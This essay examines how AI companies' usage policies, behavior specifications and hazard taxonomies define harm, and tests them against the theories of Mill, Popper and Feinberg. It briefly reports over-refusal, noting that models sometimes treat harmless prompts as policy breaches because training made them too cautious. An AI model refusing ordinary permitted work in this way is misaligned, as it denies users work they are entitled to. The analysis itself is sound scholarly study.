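# Whose Definition of Harm: Offense, Misinformation and Contested Categories in AI Policy

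## Rules against harm in AI systems and the claim that they are neutral

A chatbot is a program built on a language model, which generates text in reply to what a person types. The model can produce nearly any kind of text, so the company that develops it sets rules for what people may ask and how the model should answer. Most of the strict rules concern harm. Few people dispute that killing, fraud and the sexual abuse of children are harms. But AI companies, standards bodies and governments also apply the word to insult, hatred, falsehood and disrespect for a culture, and people disagree about whether these harm anyone at all.

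People often defend rules against harm in AI systems as neutral, arguing that a company with hundreds of millions of users cannot build its model around one idea of the good life but can forbid what everybody wants to avoid. How far this defense holds depends on what "harm" covers, which is defined in several kinds of documents that bind different parties.

### The documents and whom they bind

A usage policy, which many companies call an acceptable use policy, sets out what people may do with an AI system. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that they make the rules legally binding through terms of service or a model's license. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026 for ChatGPT and the company's other products, list forbidden uses without defining harm. The forbidden uses include threats,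 harassment, defamation, weapons development, fraud, real-money gambling and academic dishonesty. Someone who breaks the rules may lose access, and may appeal. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, business customers also promise not to let their end users break OpenAI's policies.

A behavior specification describes how a model should respond. Anthropic calls its specification for the chatbot Claude a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) assigns each rule a level of authority. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can switch off rules at the two highest levels, "root" and "system". Rules at lower levels are defaults, and context alone can override some of them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. The rule against gratuitous abuse is at a low level, so the model should roast a user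 who describes himself as a short, balding professor and asks for a roast. The rule against hateful content about groups defined by a protected trait, such as race, religion or disability, is at root level. The model may show or discuss such content for criticism or teaching, but no user can waive the rule.

OpenAI's usage policy and its Model Spec do not cover the same harms. The usage policy bans scams and spam, but the Model Spec hardly treats them, because the wrong lies in what a person does with the text afterwards. A polite request for payment can be worded the same way whether or not the invoice is real. The usage policy also forbids harassment and hate-based violence, but it does not list misinformation or hateful speech as such, while the Model Spec bars hateful text outright. A model can therefore refuse to write text that the usage policy does not clearly forbid. Klyman noticed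 the same pattern across the industry in 2024. Developers train their models to be polite, for instance, without forbidding anyone to generate rude text.

Words such as "hateful" or "violent" are too vague for testing or filtering at scale, and two further tools make them usable. A hazard taxonomy lists categories of harmful content, usually with a definition for each. It doesn't oblige anyone to follow it, but developers use it to test models, sort training examples and decide what a filter should catch. A moderation classifier is a separate model that assigns a text to those categories, usually with a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it acts. If a joke scores 0.8 for hate, the system blocks it when the threshold is 0.7 but allows it when the threshold is 0.9.

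Frontier safety frameworks differ from all of these in that a company states what it will do itself, before and after release, about catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's Preparedness Framework as dealing with the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. The framework does not cover insults or misleading posts.

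In most of these documents, the company that writes the rule also defines harm. Belli (2026), who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, objects to this in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*. He points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, an AI safety law, both rely mainly on self-assessment, in which the company runs the tests, defines the harmful behavior and publishes its framework without outside confirmation. He contrasts this with food, where European law defines "safe" and national authorities take samples. His piece is an opinion article and he wants regulation, but his description agrees with Klyman's finding that developers alone decide what counts as acceptable use. China is a partial exception because the government defines some of the harms, though that does not by itself make the definitions neutral. Klyman reports that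 official guidance of February 2024 names 31 risks that developers there must guard against, including subversion of state power and the spread of "false and harmful information".

### How a word becomes a refusal

A company can apply its policy on harm at several steps before a model refuses a user's request. The first step comes before training. OpenAI reported that it reduced the amount of some kinds of content that broke its usage policies, such as erotic text, in the training data for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. It then fine-tuned the model, training it further on chosen examples, to refuse direct requests for illicit advice.

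Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Meta named the risks it wanted this training to reduce in its model Llama 2, and Klyman found that they correspond to the acceptable use policy in the model's license. A contract term for users thus also shapes how the model behaves. During a chat, a moderation classifier may also screen the model's output. Developers can also cut off a user's access. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes doing this when the company detects someone trying to use its tools to plan or carry out violence.

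A model usually has to learn more than a list of forbidden words. In one example in OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter. OpenAI wants the model to give the answer, four-thirds of pi or about 4.19 cubic meters, and to note that explosives are dangerous. In the companion example, the user adds that he wants help building the bomb and needs to buy enough explosives, and OpenAI wants the model to refuse. The calculation is the same and the formula is in any schoolbook, but OpenAI reasons that helping after the user has declared his purpose would implicitly endorse it. So even in this simple case, the rule depends on the user's intention and the meaning of the company's own conduct, as well as the danger of the information.

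Errors enter at every step. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the specification, partly because training can teach the wrong lesson and cannot cover every situation. Excessive caution is common enough that Anthropic measured how often Claude 3 treated harmless prompts as policy breaches. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of a company's rule, since it may come from the rule itself, from training that made the model too cautious, or from a threshold that someone set low.

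### Why a rule against harm might be neutral

The neutrality claim has its philosophical roots in John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may exercise power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". It may not do so merely for his own good, or because his neighbors think he would be wiser or better if he behaved differently. Mill did not think that harm to others always justified interference. The principle appeals to a divided society because an official who applies it has to ask only whether somebody else gets hurt, and does not have to decide which religion is true or which pleasures are worth having.

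Mill was concerned with the pressure of public opinion as well as the law, so his principle applies to private power too. But a chatbot's refusal is a mild use of power, since the user can write the text himself or go to a competitor. Company rules also restrict more than Mill's principle would. OpenAI forbids the use of its services to promote or facilitate self-harm or disordered eating, which protects people from themselves. There may be excellent reasons for that, but Mill's principle would not justify it for adults of sound mind.

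Mill gives a reason to confine interference to harm, but he does not show that people will agree on what harm is. Karl Popper is a better source on that question. The Austrian-born philosopher wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) in New Zealand, and a central aim of the book was to explain totalitarianism. He considered it part of his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The relevant passage is in the ninth chapter. Popper had used nearly the same words in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and reality in society", which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduces in *Karl Popper on rewrites*.

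Popper compares two approaches to politics. The Utopian designs an ideal society and works toward it, while the piecemeal reformer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and fights those. Popper expects the reformer to find more agreement. The existence of an evil "can be comparatively well established", because those who suffer can judge for themselves and others can hardly deny that they would not like to change places with them. Nobody can establish the merits of an ideal society in this way, because social life is too complicated to tell whether the blueprint would work, whether it would improve anything, or how much suffering it would cause along the way. A reform of one institution, such as health insurance or an arbitration court, is easier to judge, and if it fails, the damage is small and can be corrected. Because such reforms are less risky, they are less controversial, which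 makes democratic compromise possible. Utopians who disagree about the ideal have no rational way to settle their disagreement, and Popper thought they would end up using force.

The case for neutrality is also serious when applied to a chatbot. A Catholic, an atheist, a socialist and a libertarian will never agree on what the model should promote, but all four can agree that it should not help a poisoner. They lose nothing by this rule, because each of them has to be alive and unhurt to pursue his own idea of a good life. Having no rule would favor the poisoner over his victim, so it would not be neutral. Letting the model act on its developer's view of what benefits society would not help either. OpenAI rejects that course because, it says, the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It says that it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks a rule is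 necessary for the broad range of people who use the technology. A short list of forbidden harms, open to correction, looks like Popper's piecemeal method applied to software.

### Where the agreement may fail

Popper claims only that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals, so they may still disagree about many evils. The list of pressing problems at the end of his lecture includes both helping the sick and "equalizing opportunities", and political parties have long fought over the second. His test also requires that someone suffer and that a bystander admit he would not want to be in that person's place.

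The core categories of harm, such as death, injury, child abuse and fraud, meet those conditions almost everywhere. For the contested categories (offensive, hateful, false or culturally insensitive content), the test can fail. The bystander may say that he would not complain in the sufferer's place. There may be no identifiable sufferer. Or everyone may agree that an evil exists but disagree about whether the words contributed to it. Mill's principle does not settle these cases, because he never fixed what "harm" includes. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg later tried to define it by separating harm from mere offense.

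AI policies commonly prohibit contested categories of harm. Of the 30 policies that Klyman examined in early 2024, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation and 26 prohibited harassment or abuse, while 21 named harm to children and 7 named weapons. These counts should be compared cautiously, since he counted a category only where a policy named it in nearly the same words, and a general ban on illegal content may cover child abuse without mentioning it. Together the policies contained 127 different prohibitions, and the number in each ranged from 69 at Anthropic to 14 at Writer, a smaller company. Some of that variation comes from drafting style, but it still does not look as if the companies were all copying one self-evident list of harms.

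OpenAI does not claim that all its rules are neutral. It writes that value-laden decisions determine what "helpful and safe" means, and that models often work where "there is no one morally correct answer". The company treats this as a reason to publish its choices so that people can dispute them. That is a reasonable answer, but it defends the rules as open to criticism rather than as neutral.

In the first of four example requests, a user asks for instructions for poisoning someone. This is easy to classify as harmful because the victim would fall ill or die, and people want to avoid that whatever their religion or politics. People can still argue about how much toxicology a nurse or a crime novelist should get, and OpenAI tries to draw the line between neutral, factual information and detailed, actionable steps. But both sides of that argument agree that poisoning is evil, and they disagree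 only about how much useful information to withhold to prevent it.

In the second, a user asks for a joke mocking a religion. A believer may feel real distress and take the joke as an attack on himself and his community. Another reader may see it as criticism of an idea, no different from a joke about a political party. The two can agree on every fact about the joke and its audience and still disagree about whether it harms anyone.

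The third request is for a social media post that uses only true facts to suggest that a vaccine is dangerous. Nearly everyone agrees that preventable disease is bad, but whether the post would make anyone ill depends on what its readers conclude and then do. Someone also has to judge whether its overall impression is misleading.

The last is a limerick mocking a king, which is ordinary satire in many countries and a crime in some monarchies. OpenAI instructs its model to respect applicable law, including local law where the company deploys it locally, and to tell the user what kind of content it has left out and why. The model could refuse on legal grounds without finding that the limerick had hurt anyone.

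## Feinberg's tests for harm and for offense

In the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (1984–1988), the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg asked which acts a state may make criminal. He defined harm in the first volume, *Harm to Others* (1984), and offense in the second, *Offense to Others* (1985). Mill had called the prevention of harm to others the only purpose that justifies coercion. Feinberg held that it is always "a good reason" for a criminal law, provided that the law would work and that nothing else would work as well without doing more damage to other values. This left room for a second good reason, the prevention of serious offense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he accepted no others. He held that a state may not coerce a competent adult for his own good or punish an act merely because it is immoral.

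### Harm as a wrongful setback to interests

Feinberg defines harming someone as both setting back his interests and wronging him. A tennis professional who loses a match and a shopkeeper whose rival sells a better product are both worse off, but neither has been harmed, because nobody has wronged them. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, describe a wrong without a setback, in which a thief takes an old shirt that its owner had forgotten and would have thrown away. The thief wrongs the owner but leaves him no worse off. The shirt then reaches a destitute man, and the owner takes it back. The destitute man loses something he badly needed, but he never had a right to it, so the state has no ground to intervene.

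A person has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, so that he gains or loses depending on how it turns out. In his 1977 essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg separates two kinds of interest. Welfare interests are interests in what a person needs whatever he wants to do with his life, such as health and enough money. He has an interest in his health even if he does not care about it. Ulterior interests are his long-range aims, and Feinberg's examples include writing a book, raising a family, building a dream house and advancing a cause. A person has an ulterior interest only because he wants the thing, and loses it if he stops wanting it.

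Wanting something badly is not enough to create an interest, however. A football fan who has placed no bet may long for his team to win and still have no stake in the result. To create an interest, a want has to be stable, and its object has to be something the person can reasonably hope for and influence by his own efforts. Disappointment is therefore not harm in itself, and neither is sympathy. A stranger who sees a hit-and-run driver knock someone down may feel miserable, but the driver has not harmed the stranger. He has harmed the victim, and also the victim's parents if they love their child, because they have a lasting stake in the child's life.

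Welfare interests explain most of the agreement on the core categories. Poison and fraud damage things that a Catholic and an atheist both need. Ulterior interests are harder to handle, because Feinberg's list of them includes "advancing a cause." A missionary who has given thirty years to his church has a real stake in its reputation, and that interest could be set back by a joke that made people laugh at the church, a good argument for atheism, or a better preacher at a nearby church. If all of these counted as harm, religious debate would have to stop.

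Feinberg can avoid that result because he also requires a wrong, and he can say that the missionary has no right to be free from argument or ridicule. Most liberals would agree, but this is a judgment about rights, and it cannot be derived from the missionary's interests. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses a general version of this difficulty, raised by the philosopher Joseph Raz: judgments about harm depend on earlier judgments about people's rights and duties, so the harm principle cannot tell us what those rights and duties are.

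### Offense and the ride on the bus

Offense, in Feinberg's sense, is a disliked mental state that someone wrongfully causes in another person, whether or not it sets back that person's interests. His examples, in a passage reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare, include disgust, shocked sensibilities, irritation, embarrassment, shame, boredom and some kinds of anger and fear.

To test whether such states could ever justify a law, Feinberg asks the reader to imagine a bus ride. You are hurrying to an important appointment. One passenger scratches his fingernails across a slate. Others eat revolting things, desecrate a flag and have sex in the seats. Still others frighten, humiliate or merely bore you. Nobody touches you, and you get off as healthy and as rich as you got on. You could leave at any stop, but you would miss the appointment. Feinberg expected that even a very tolerant reader would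 think the law should be able to prevent at least one of these scenes, even though it harms no one.

Feinberg still treated offense as less serious than harm. Offended states pass, he wrote, "leaving us as whole and undamaged as we were before". A broken arm still limits what a person can do a month later, while disgust at a fellow passenger usually ends with the journey or soon after. He modeled his approach on nuisance law, under which a court weighs the neighbors' discomfort from a noise or smell against the usefulness of whatever produces it. According to Pomona College's teaching notes on his theory, he wanted light punishments for offensive behavior, about the level of a parking ticket.

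Feinberg also worried about how much the offense principle might prohibit. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, a chapter of his 1973 textbook, he points out that people take genuine offense at advertisements and inane chatter, and that prejudice makes some people feel disgust at innocent conduct. He therefore set two conditions for prohibition. The conduct had to be of a kind that would offend almost anyone chosen at random from the whole nation, regardless of sect, race, age or sex, and people had to be unable to avoid it without unreasonable effort. A nude passenger near the front of a bus meets the second condition, since the others can escape only by getting off. "When an 'obscene' book sits on a shelf, who is there to be offended?" Feinberg asked. An obscene novel doesn't meet the condition because people can easily avoid reading it, and can close it if they open it by mistake.

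### The balancing test

By the time of *Offense to Others*, Feinberg had replaced the two conditions with a longer test in which a legislator weighs how serious the offense is against how reasonable the conduct is.

The seriousness of the offense depends on:

- its magnitude, meaning how intense it is, how long it lasts and how many people would feel it;
- how easily people can avoid it;
- whether they consented to it or knowingly took the risk;
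- whether the reaction comes from an abnormal susceptibility, in which case it counts for less.

The reasonableness of the conduct depends on:

- how important it is to the person who does it;
- its value to society, which for Feinberg always includes the value of free expression;
- whether he could do it at another time or place where it would give less offense;
- whether he acts from malice or spite;
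- the nature of the locality, since conduct that is common in one district may be startling in another.

Pornography in an adult cinema seriously offends few people, because anyone who dislikes it would have to go there to see it. The cinema also gives people who want to watch it a place to do so. Simester and von Hirsch note that Feinberg tilts the test toward liberty. A legislator may act only if the balance strongly favors prohibition.

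The discount for abnormal susceptibility prevents one person's extreme reaction from limiting everyone else's freedom. Wright, in *Harm and Offense Today*, imagines a passer-by so shocked by some disapproved behavior that she faints and bruises herself on the sidewalk. The bruises set back a welfare interest, but few others would react as she did. Wright adds that the law might also have reason to disregard such an injury if it came from a bigoted attitude.

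Feinberg did not want legislators to examine attitudes in this way. He thought that people can seldom explain why something disgusts them, and that when they try, they tend to appeal to conventional morals that the state should not enforce. If nearly everyone takes intense offense at conduct of hardly any value, "prohibition seems reasonable even when the protected sensibilities are not".

Simester and von Hirsch think this is a serious mistake. A stranger who objects to a man's luminous orange tie because such ties get on his nerves has not shown that the man did anything wrong. He needs a further reason, such as that the man wore it to insult the people at a St. Patrick's Day ball. Without that requirement, they argue, the test depends too heavily on how tolerant the public happens to be. Begging could become a crime once enough people found it irritating enough, even if the beggar had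 no other way to live. They call this "aesthetic majoritarianism". They want the state to ask first whether the conduct wrongs anyone, for example by insulting him or by forcing someone else's intimate life on him, and only then to weigh how many people are offended and how intensely. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a Rutgers University dissertation, defends a similar definition of offensive conduct, as conduct that treats people without due consideration or respect.

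The drawback of this correction is that a legislator has to decide whether people are right to take offense, whereas Feinberg's test only requires counting those who are offended. Simester and von Hirsch admit that the norms behind a claim of offense may be open to dispute. But they also have an example that is hard for Feinberg. Suppose people in Alabama still observed a convention against physical contact between the races in public, and an interracial couple held hands in a park. Many onlookers might be strongly affronted. Feinberg can protect the couple by giving great weight to their freedom and little to the onlookers' inconvenience, but Simester and von Hirsch can say directly that the couple have done nothing offensive.

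### Profound offense, Skokie and racial insults

The comparison with nuisance works for a bad smell, but Feinberg argued that nuisance law was an inadequate model for what he called profound offense. Examples include a believer's feelings about the desecration of a sacred object, or a family's about the mistreatment of a corpse. People can feel profound offense without witnessing the conduct, because knowing that it happens is enough. They also think the conduct is wrong in itself, largely apart from the distress it causes them.

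If offense at the bare knowledge of conduct counts, no one can avoid it by looking away, and the state could prohibit nearly anything done in private. Feinberg replied that someone who wants to punish unwitnessed and harmless acts must rely either on the offense principle or, tacitly, on legal moralism, the view that the state may punish immorality as such. The offense principle would require showing that distress at the mere thought of the conduct outweighs the freedom of the people who do it in private, which will rarely be possible. Simester and von Hirsch point out that Feinberg conceded it could be possible if enough people were upset.

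Skokie, Illinois, was the American test of these ideas. In 1977 the National Socialist Party of America, a small neo-Nazi group, asked to demonstrate there. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Village of Skokie v. National Socialist Party of America*, some 40,500 of the village's approximately 70,000 residents were Jews, and between 5,000 and 7,000 of those had survived Nazi concentration camps. Garvey, reviewing a book on the case, writes that thirty to fifty Nazis wanted to march up and down in front of the village hall for half an hour.

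The residents could easily have avoided the march, in the ordinary sense, by staying away from the village hall for an afternoon. But a survivor who stayed at home would still have known that men with swastikas were marching in his village. The offense was intense, widely felt, and aimed at particular people, which made it far more personal than a general dislike of other people's vices. The marchers' strongest claim was that political speech has high social value. Feinberg did not accept this defense because he regarded the display, in front of those residents, as a menacing insult with no real political content. On that view, the balance goes against the march, since the Nazis could also have gone elsewhere and their spite counts against them.

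Much depends on the claim that the march had no political content. The courts disagreed and held that the Constitution protected the display. One can find the party's ideas loathsome and still think its symbols express political ideas. An official who could decide that they do not would have considerable power over unpopular movements.

Racial insults show why Feinberg needed to move away from his early conditions. A slur against one passenger on a bus might leave most of the others indifferent, so a strict requirement that conduct offend almost everybody would leave minorities unprotected from insults aimed at them. In his later test, the number of people offended is only one consideration, which intense distress in a small group can outweigh, and a malicious slur has little value to weigh against the offense. Simester and von Hirsch justify protection differently, holding that human dignity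 gives people a claim against intentionally demeaning treatment. A speaker violates that claim even if his victim laughs off the insult. They also hold that insults may have a greater effect on vulnerable groups. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking profound offence seriously*, also appeals to dignity, following Kant, in deciding when a state may limit racist and anti-religious expression. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, classifies hate speech as harm rather than offense.

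Simester and von Hirsch doubt that many insults should be crimes. They write that everyone needs "a certain thickness of skin" in a society where people hold opposing beliefs, and that some ways of life, including some religions, involve opposing others.

### A religious joke, asked for in private and posted at a believer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a joke mocking a religion, reads it alone and closes the window. Then suppose he posts the same joke as a reply to a woman who has just written about her faith.

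The private joke does not set back her interests, since she does not know about it. The posted joke may make her angry for an evening, but Feinberg does not count that as harm. If he posts fifty such jokes in a month and she leaves the site where she finds her customers, he has damaged her livelihood, so his campaign is harmful even though no single joke was.

Some believers would reject this analysis. Wright points out that people may believe God will punish them if they fail to stop others from doing what he forbids. To someone who believes this, a blasphemous joke threatens his own safety, even if it is told in private. A secular official will call his complaint offense, which assumes that the belief is false, or at least that the state may act as though it were. That is probably the right policy for a country of many religions, but it is not neutral between the believer and his critics.

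The table applies the balancing test to both versions of the joke.

| Factor | Private chat | Posted at a believer | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Only the user reads it | Possibly intense, and lasting while the post stays up | Whether a large religion deserves more protection because more people take offense |
| Avoidability | Believers need not ask for it | She sees it before she can avoid it, but can block him afterwards | How much trouble people should take to avoid mockery |
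| Consent | The user requested it | None, unless she had joined a debate or a comedy forum | Whether writing publicly about one's faith invites ridicule |
| Susceptibility | No unwilling reader | Depends on how other people would react | Whether to compare her with the average citizen or the average believer |
| Importance to the user | Often slight, greater if he has left the religion and is mocking his upbringing | The same | How much amusement or personal release is worth |
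| Social value | Free expression | The same, though less if he attacks her instead of a doctrine | Whether the joke is criticism or contempt |
| Alternatives | He has already chosen a discreet place | He could post it on his own page | Whether criticism should reach the people it criticizes |
| Malice | No sign of it | Likely if he picked her in order to hurt her | How much a bad motive should count against speech that is otherwise acceptable |
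| Locality | A private conversation | A satire page or a memorial page | Whose customs set the standard |

In the private version, almost nothing counts toward seriousness except the profound offense of believers who know that the chatbot will write such jokes for anyone who asks. They cannot avoid knowing this, but Feinberg gives their offense little weight against what a man reads alone. People who disagree completely about blasphemy can still agree that this man asked for the joke and that no believer had to read it, so the test settles the case without first deciding the value of religion.

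The public version is harder. A single joke in reply to someone who debates religion every day should probably remain permissible, given the tilt toward liberty. The same joke on a page where she is mourning her father is much harder to defend. Between those cases, people will weigh the same facts differently. The magnitude factor also has the uncomfortable result of giving larger religions more protection, since a joke about a religion with a billion followers offends more people than a joke about a sect of two hundred. Someone who thinks that minorities need protection most will want to reverse that, but will need a reason other than the number of people offended.

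Simester and von Hirsch would first ask whether the joke wrongs her. The conduct itself has to be insulting, for instance because the speaker intends it to be grossly derogatory and others understand it that way; her feeling insulted is not enough. A joke about the stupidity of a doctrine's followers would meet that condition, while a joke about the doctrine might not. Many believers do not separate the doctrine from its followers so neatly, so the test requires a judgment about religion at the start rather than when the factors are weighed.

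### When every side claims harm

Feinberg's scheme limits the state only if officials keep claims of harm separate from claims of offense and immorality. Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argues that American politics had stopped doing this. Liberals had once used the harm principle against people who wanted to prohibit conduct as immoral. By the 1990s, people who wanted prohibitions had learned to make harm arguments too, on issues such as pornography, prostitution and drugs. The "broken windows" theory of policing helped them because it treats minor disorder as a cause of serious crime, which allows a nuisance to be classed as a harm.

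Harcourt begins with Chicago, where fourteen neighborhoods voted in November 1998 to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Counting earlier votes, more than 15% of the city had voted itself dry. Residents could still drink at home. The campaign targeted the businesses' effect on the neighborhood, whereas an old temperance campaign would have condemned drinking as a vice. Harcourt argues that once both sides can plausibly claim harm, the harm principle can't resolve the dispute, because it gives no method for comparing one harm with another. It does exclude arguments that mention no harm, but hardly anyone makes those any more.

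One reply is that Harcourt criticizes a looser principle than Feinberg's. Jacobson (2000) points out that later writers adopted the name "harm principle" without Feinberg's idea that harming involves wronging, so they typically treat any harm as a reason to interfere. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, also finds many different principles under that name and notes that many objections apply to only some of them. Under Feinberg's version, a Chicago campaigner has to say whose right a tavern violates as well as what it does to the street, and has to be correct about the facts. The move from vice to harm at least made the argument easier to test, since crime figures can show that closing a tavern made no difference, but no figures could show that drinking is not a sin.

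Feinberg's offense principle also reduces the incentive to exaggerate. Thacher, a scholar of public policy, notes that both sides in the debate over order maintenance, the policing of minor disorder, often judge it by its indirect effects on serious crime rather than by its direct effects. People who dislike having someone urinate in their doorway then have to claim that it leads to robbery. If offense counts in its own right, they can make their actual complaint, and a legislator can weigh it as offense, subject to Feinberg's limits.

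These replies save the definition, but they move the disagreement to what counts as a wrong. Holtug (2002), in *The harm principle*, argues that the principle fails to protect liberty if any negative effect counts as harm, and he considers moralizing the concept of harm instead. The more moral content the concept has, the less it can serve as common ground for people whose morals differ. *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle* (2004) goes further and calls the principle an "empty vessel" that advocates can fill with whatever they like. That seems too strong, because the principle still rules out prohibitions for which nobody can identify a victim, and it makes the private joke an easy case. But Harcourt is right that calling something harmful does not settle whether anyone may stop it.

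### Whether a test for criminal law fits a private company

Feinberg wrote about crimes, but a chatbot's refusal is not a punishment and gives the user no criminal record. Simester and von Hirsch stress that punishment censures a person as a wrongdoer, which is one reason they demand proof of a wrong. Companies also have freedoms of their own, and a duty to produce everything short of harm would coerce them. A magazine editor may reject a joke because she finds it tasteless, and nobody expects her to prove that it would set back a reader's interests. When a model writes the joke, its developer supplies the words, so a refusal looks more like the editor's decision than a police officer's.

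The main argument on the other side starts from Mill's concern with private power as well as the law. A few companies now set the rules for systems that hundreds of millions of people use, often for private drafts and questions that a liberal government would not try to supervise. If several large developers refuse the same jokes, switching to a competitor helps users less. A single refusal has little effect, but refusing everyone the same request can shape what people find easy to write.

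The comparison with an editor seems right for me-too publishers and niche products, whose owners can simply state their tastes. It is weaker for a company that defends its rule as a way to prevent harm.

That company has claimed an injury to other people, so its users can fairly ask whose interests the text sets back and what right it violates. If the company has no answer, it may still keep the rule, but it should defend it as a matter of taste, reputation or its own values. Feinberg's test helps users see which of a company's reasons are about harm, though it does not determine what the company must write.

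Companies may also have a practical reason to limit rules against offense. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, accepts Feinberg's premise that being offended can restrict a person's liberty much as a nuisance does. But he argues that regulating offense can make people quicker to take it, and so increase the offense it was meant to reduce. He is writing about law, and whether a chatbot's refusals have the same effect is an open empirical question.

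The test is also harder for a developer to apply than for a court. A court hears the case after the joke has been shared, and can find out who read it, whether she could have avoided it and why the man sent it. The model has only the request, which may be worded identically in both versions. Blocking it denies the joke to the man who would have read it alone, but if the developer allows it, some users will post the joke at believers. User settings could supply evidence of consent, and local norms could stand in for the nature of the locality, but neither shows where the text will go.

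Sometimes the user reveals the context himself. If he writes that he wants to send the joke to a grieving neighbor because it will upset her, the developer knows about the malice, the unwilling reader and the setting before the model responds. A rule that refuses this request but grants the same one without the stated purpose follows Feinberg's factors fairly closely. Refusing both requires some other justification, such as the profound offense of people who will never see the joke, or the company's wish not to mock anyone's religion.

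## How lists of AI harms grew beyond injury and loss

Developers whose models refuse religious jokes work from lists of harm categories, which usually include hateful or offensive content. They seldom ask whose interests a particular joke would set back. Most of the lists borrow heavily from earlier ones, some of which were written for purposes other than preventing harm.

### From comment sections to chatbots

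Companies and public bodies wrote acceptable use policies long before chatbots existed, for websites, cloud services, school networks and library computers. These policies mostly cover what the owner of a service does not want on it, which includes more than harm. Klyman mentions public libraries that forbid patrons to 3D-print untraceable guns, sex toys and swastikas. The gun could kill someone, while the swastika offends people and the sex toy embarrasses them. A library can reasonably refuse all three, but it needs a different justification for refusing the gun, which a simple list of banned items does not show.

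One way of measuring bad text came from newspaper comment sections. Jigsaw, a Google unit, built a classifier called Perspective to help publishers moderate comments, and its best-known category is "toxicity". Egal and Taskin (2026) compared the categories of 17 safety systems in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*. They record the definition of a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave a discussion. An editor who wants readers to stay and talk has good reason to measure this, but a comment can be toxic in this sense without setting back anyone's interests.

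Researchers then applied the same score to language models. In 2020 Samuel Gehman and colleagues published RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for a model to complete, and used Perspective to score the completions. This turned a tool for keeping people in a conversation into a test of a model's safety, although when someone talks to a chatbot alone, there are no other commenters who might leave.

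In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, described a broader set of 21 risks in six groups. The groups were discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; misinformation; leaks of private or dangerous information; malicious uses; the effects of treating a model as a person; and damage to jobs and the environment. They included both observed and anticipated risks. That breadth suits a research agenda, because listing a doubtful risk for study does little harm. If the same risk goes on a list of things to forbid and the doubt was justified, users lose something.

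Early industry advice was narrower. Klyman quotes 2022 best practices in which Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs told developers to prohibit "material harm", such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). The policies he examined two years later contained 127 different prohibitions.

Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, explain in unusual detail how they made such a list. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, was already known for its speed tests of AI systems. A small group of its members spent ten weeks on a hazard taxonomy for the benchmark, which is a standard set of tests. They reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, more than 50 test datasets and more than 50 research and policy papers. They also read at least ten sets of community guidelines from trust and safety departments, which police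 what people post online, and interviewed 12 experts from civil society. The taxonomy had 13 categories, and the first version of the benchmark had test prompts for seven of them.

Companies' filters now resemble this list. Meta's Llama Guard, a classifier that screens a chatbot's inputs and outputs, originally had a single category for "Violence and Hate". Versions 3 and 4 have 14 categories, according to Egal and Taskin, and 13 of those match the MLCommons list almost word for word. The other covers the abuse of tools that run code. But Vidgen and colleagues had already drawn on company rules. One reason they give for not limiting their hazards to illegal conduct is that AI companies restrict more than the law does. Meta's filter and the MLCommons benchmark are therefore not independent judgments of what is harmful.

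Copying has the same effect among smaller developers. Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used the Llama 2 license, which contains Meta's prohibitions. The policies of BigCode, BigScience and Databricks matched on more than 90% of the 127 categories he compared.

### How drafters bring a disputed category in

The definitions of harm that drafters adopt are too broad to exclude much, though a precise one could keep disputed categories off a list. Vidgen and colleagues use an engineering standard's definition, "a negative event or negative social development entailing value damage or loss to people", under which the tennis professional's lost match would count as harm. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as "physical, psychological or other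 form of damage to third-parties", and the words "or other form" allow any other kind of damage to be added. Unlike Feinberg's, neither definition requires that anyone has done wrong.

The definition does little to determine what counts as harm, so that depends on the choice of examples. Vidgen and colleagues gave priority to hazards that were widely recognized as illegal or that posed especially high risks to society or to individuals. Anyone can check illegality against criminal codes, but judging which risks are especially high depends on the drafters' own view of what is dangerous.

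Some companies give examples of harm without defining it. Klyman quotes Meta's description of the risks it wanted to reduce in Llama 2, one of which is "hateful and harmful activities", such as defamation, self-harm, eating disorders and discrimination. Defamation damages another person's reputation, while self-harm and eating disorders endanger a person's own health. Discrimination can range from refusing someone a job to making an unfair remark. Meta's examples give no rule for deciding whether other activities belong in the category.

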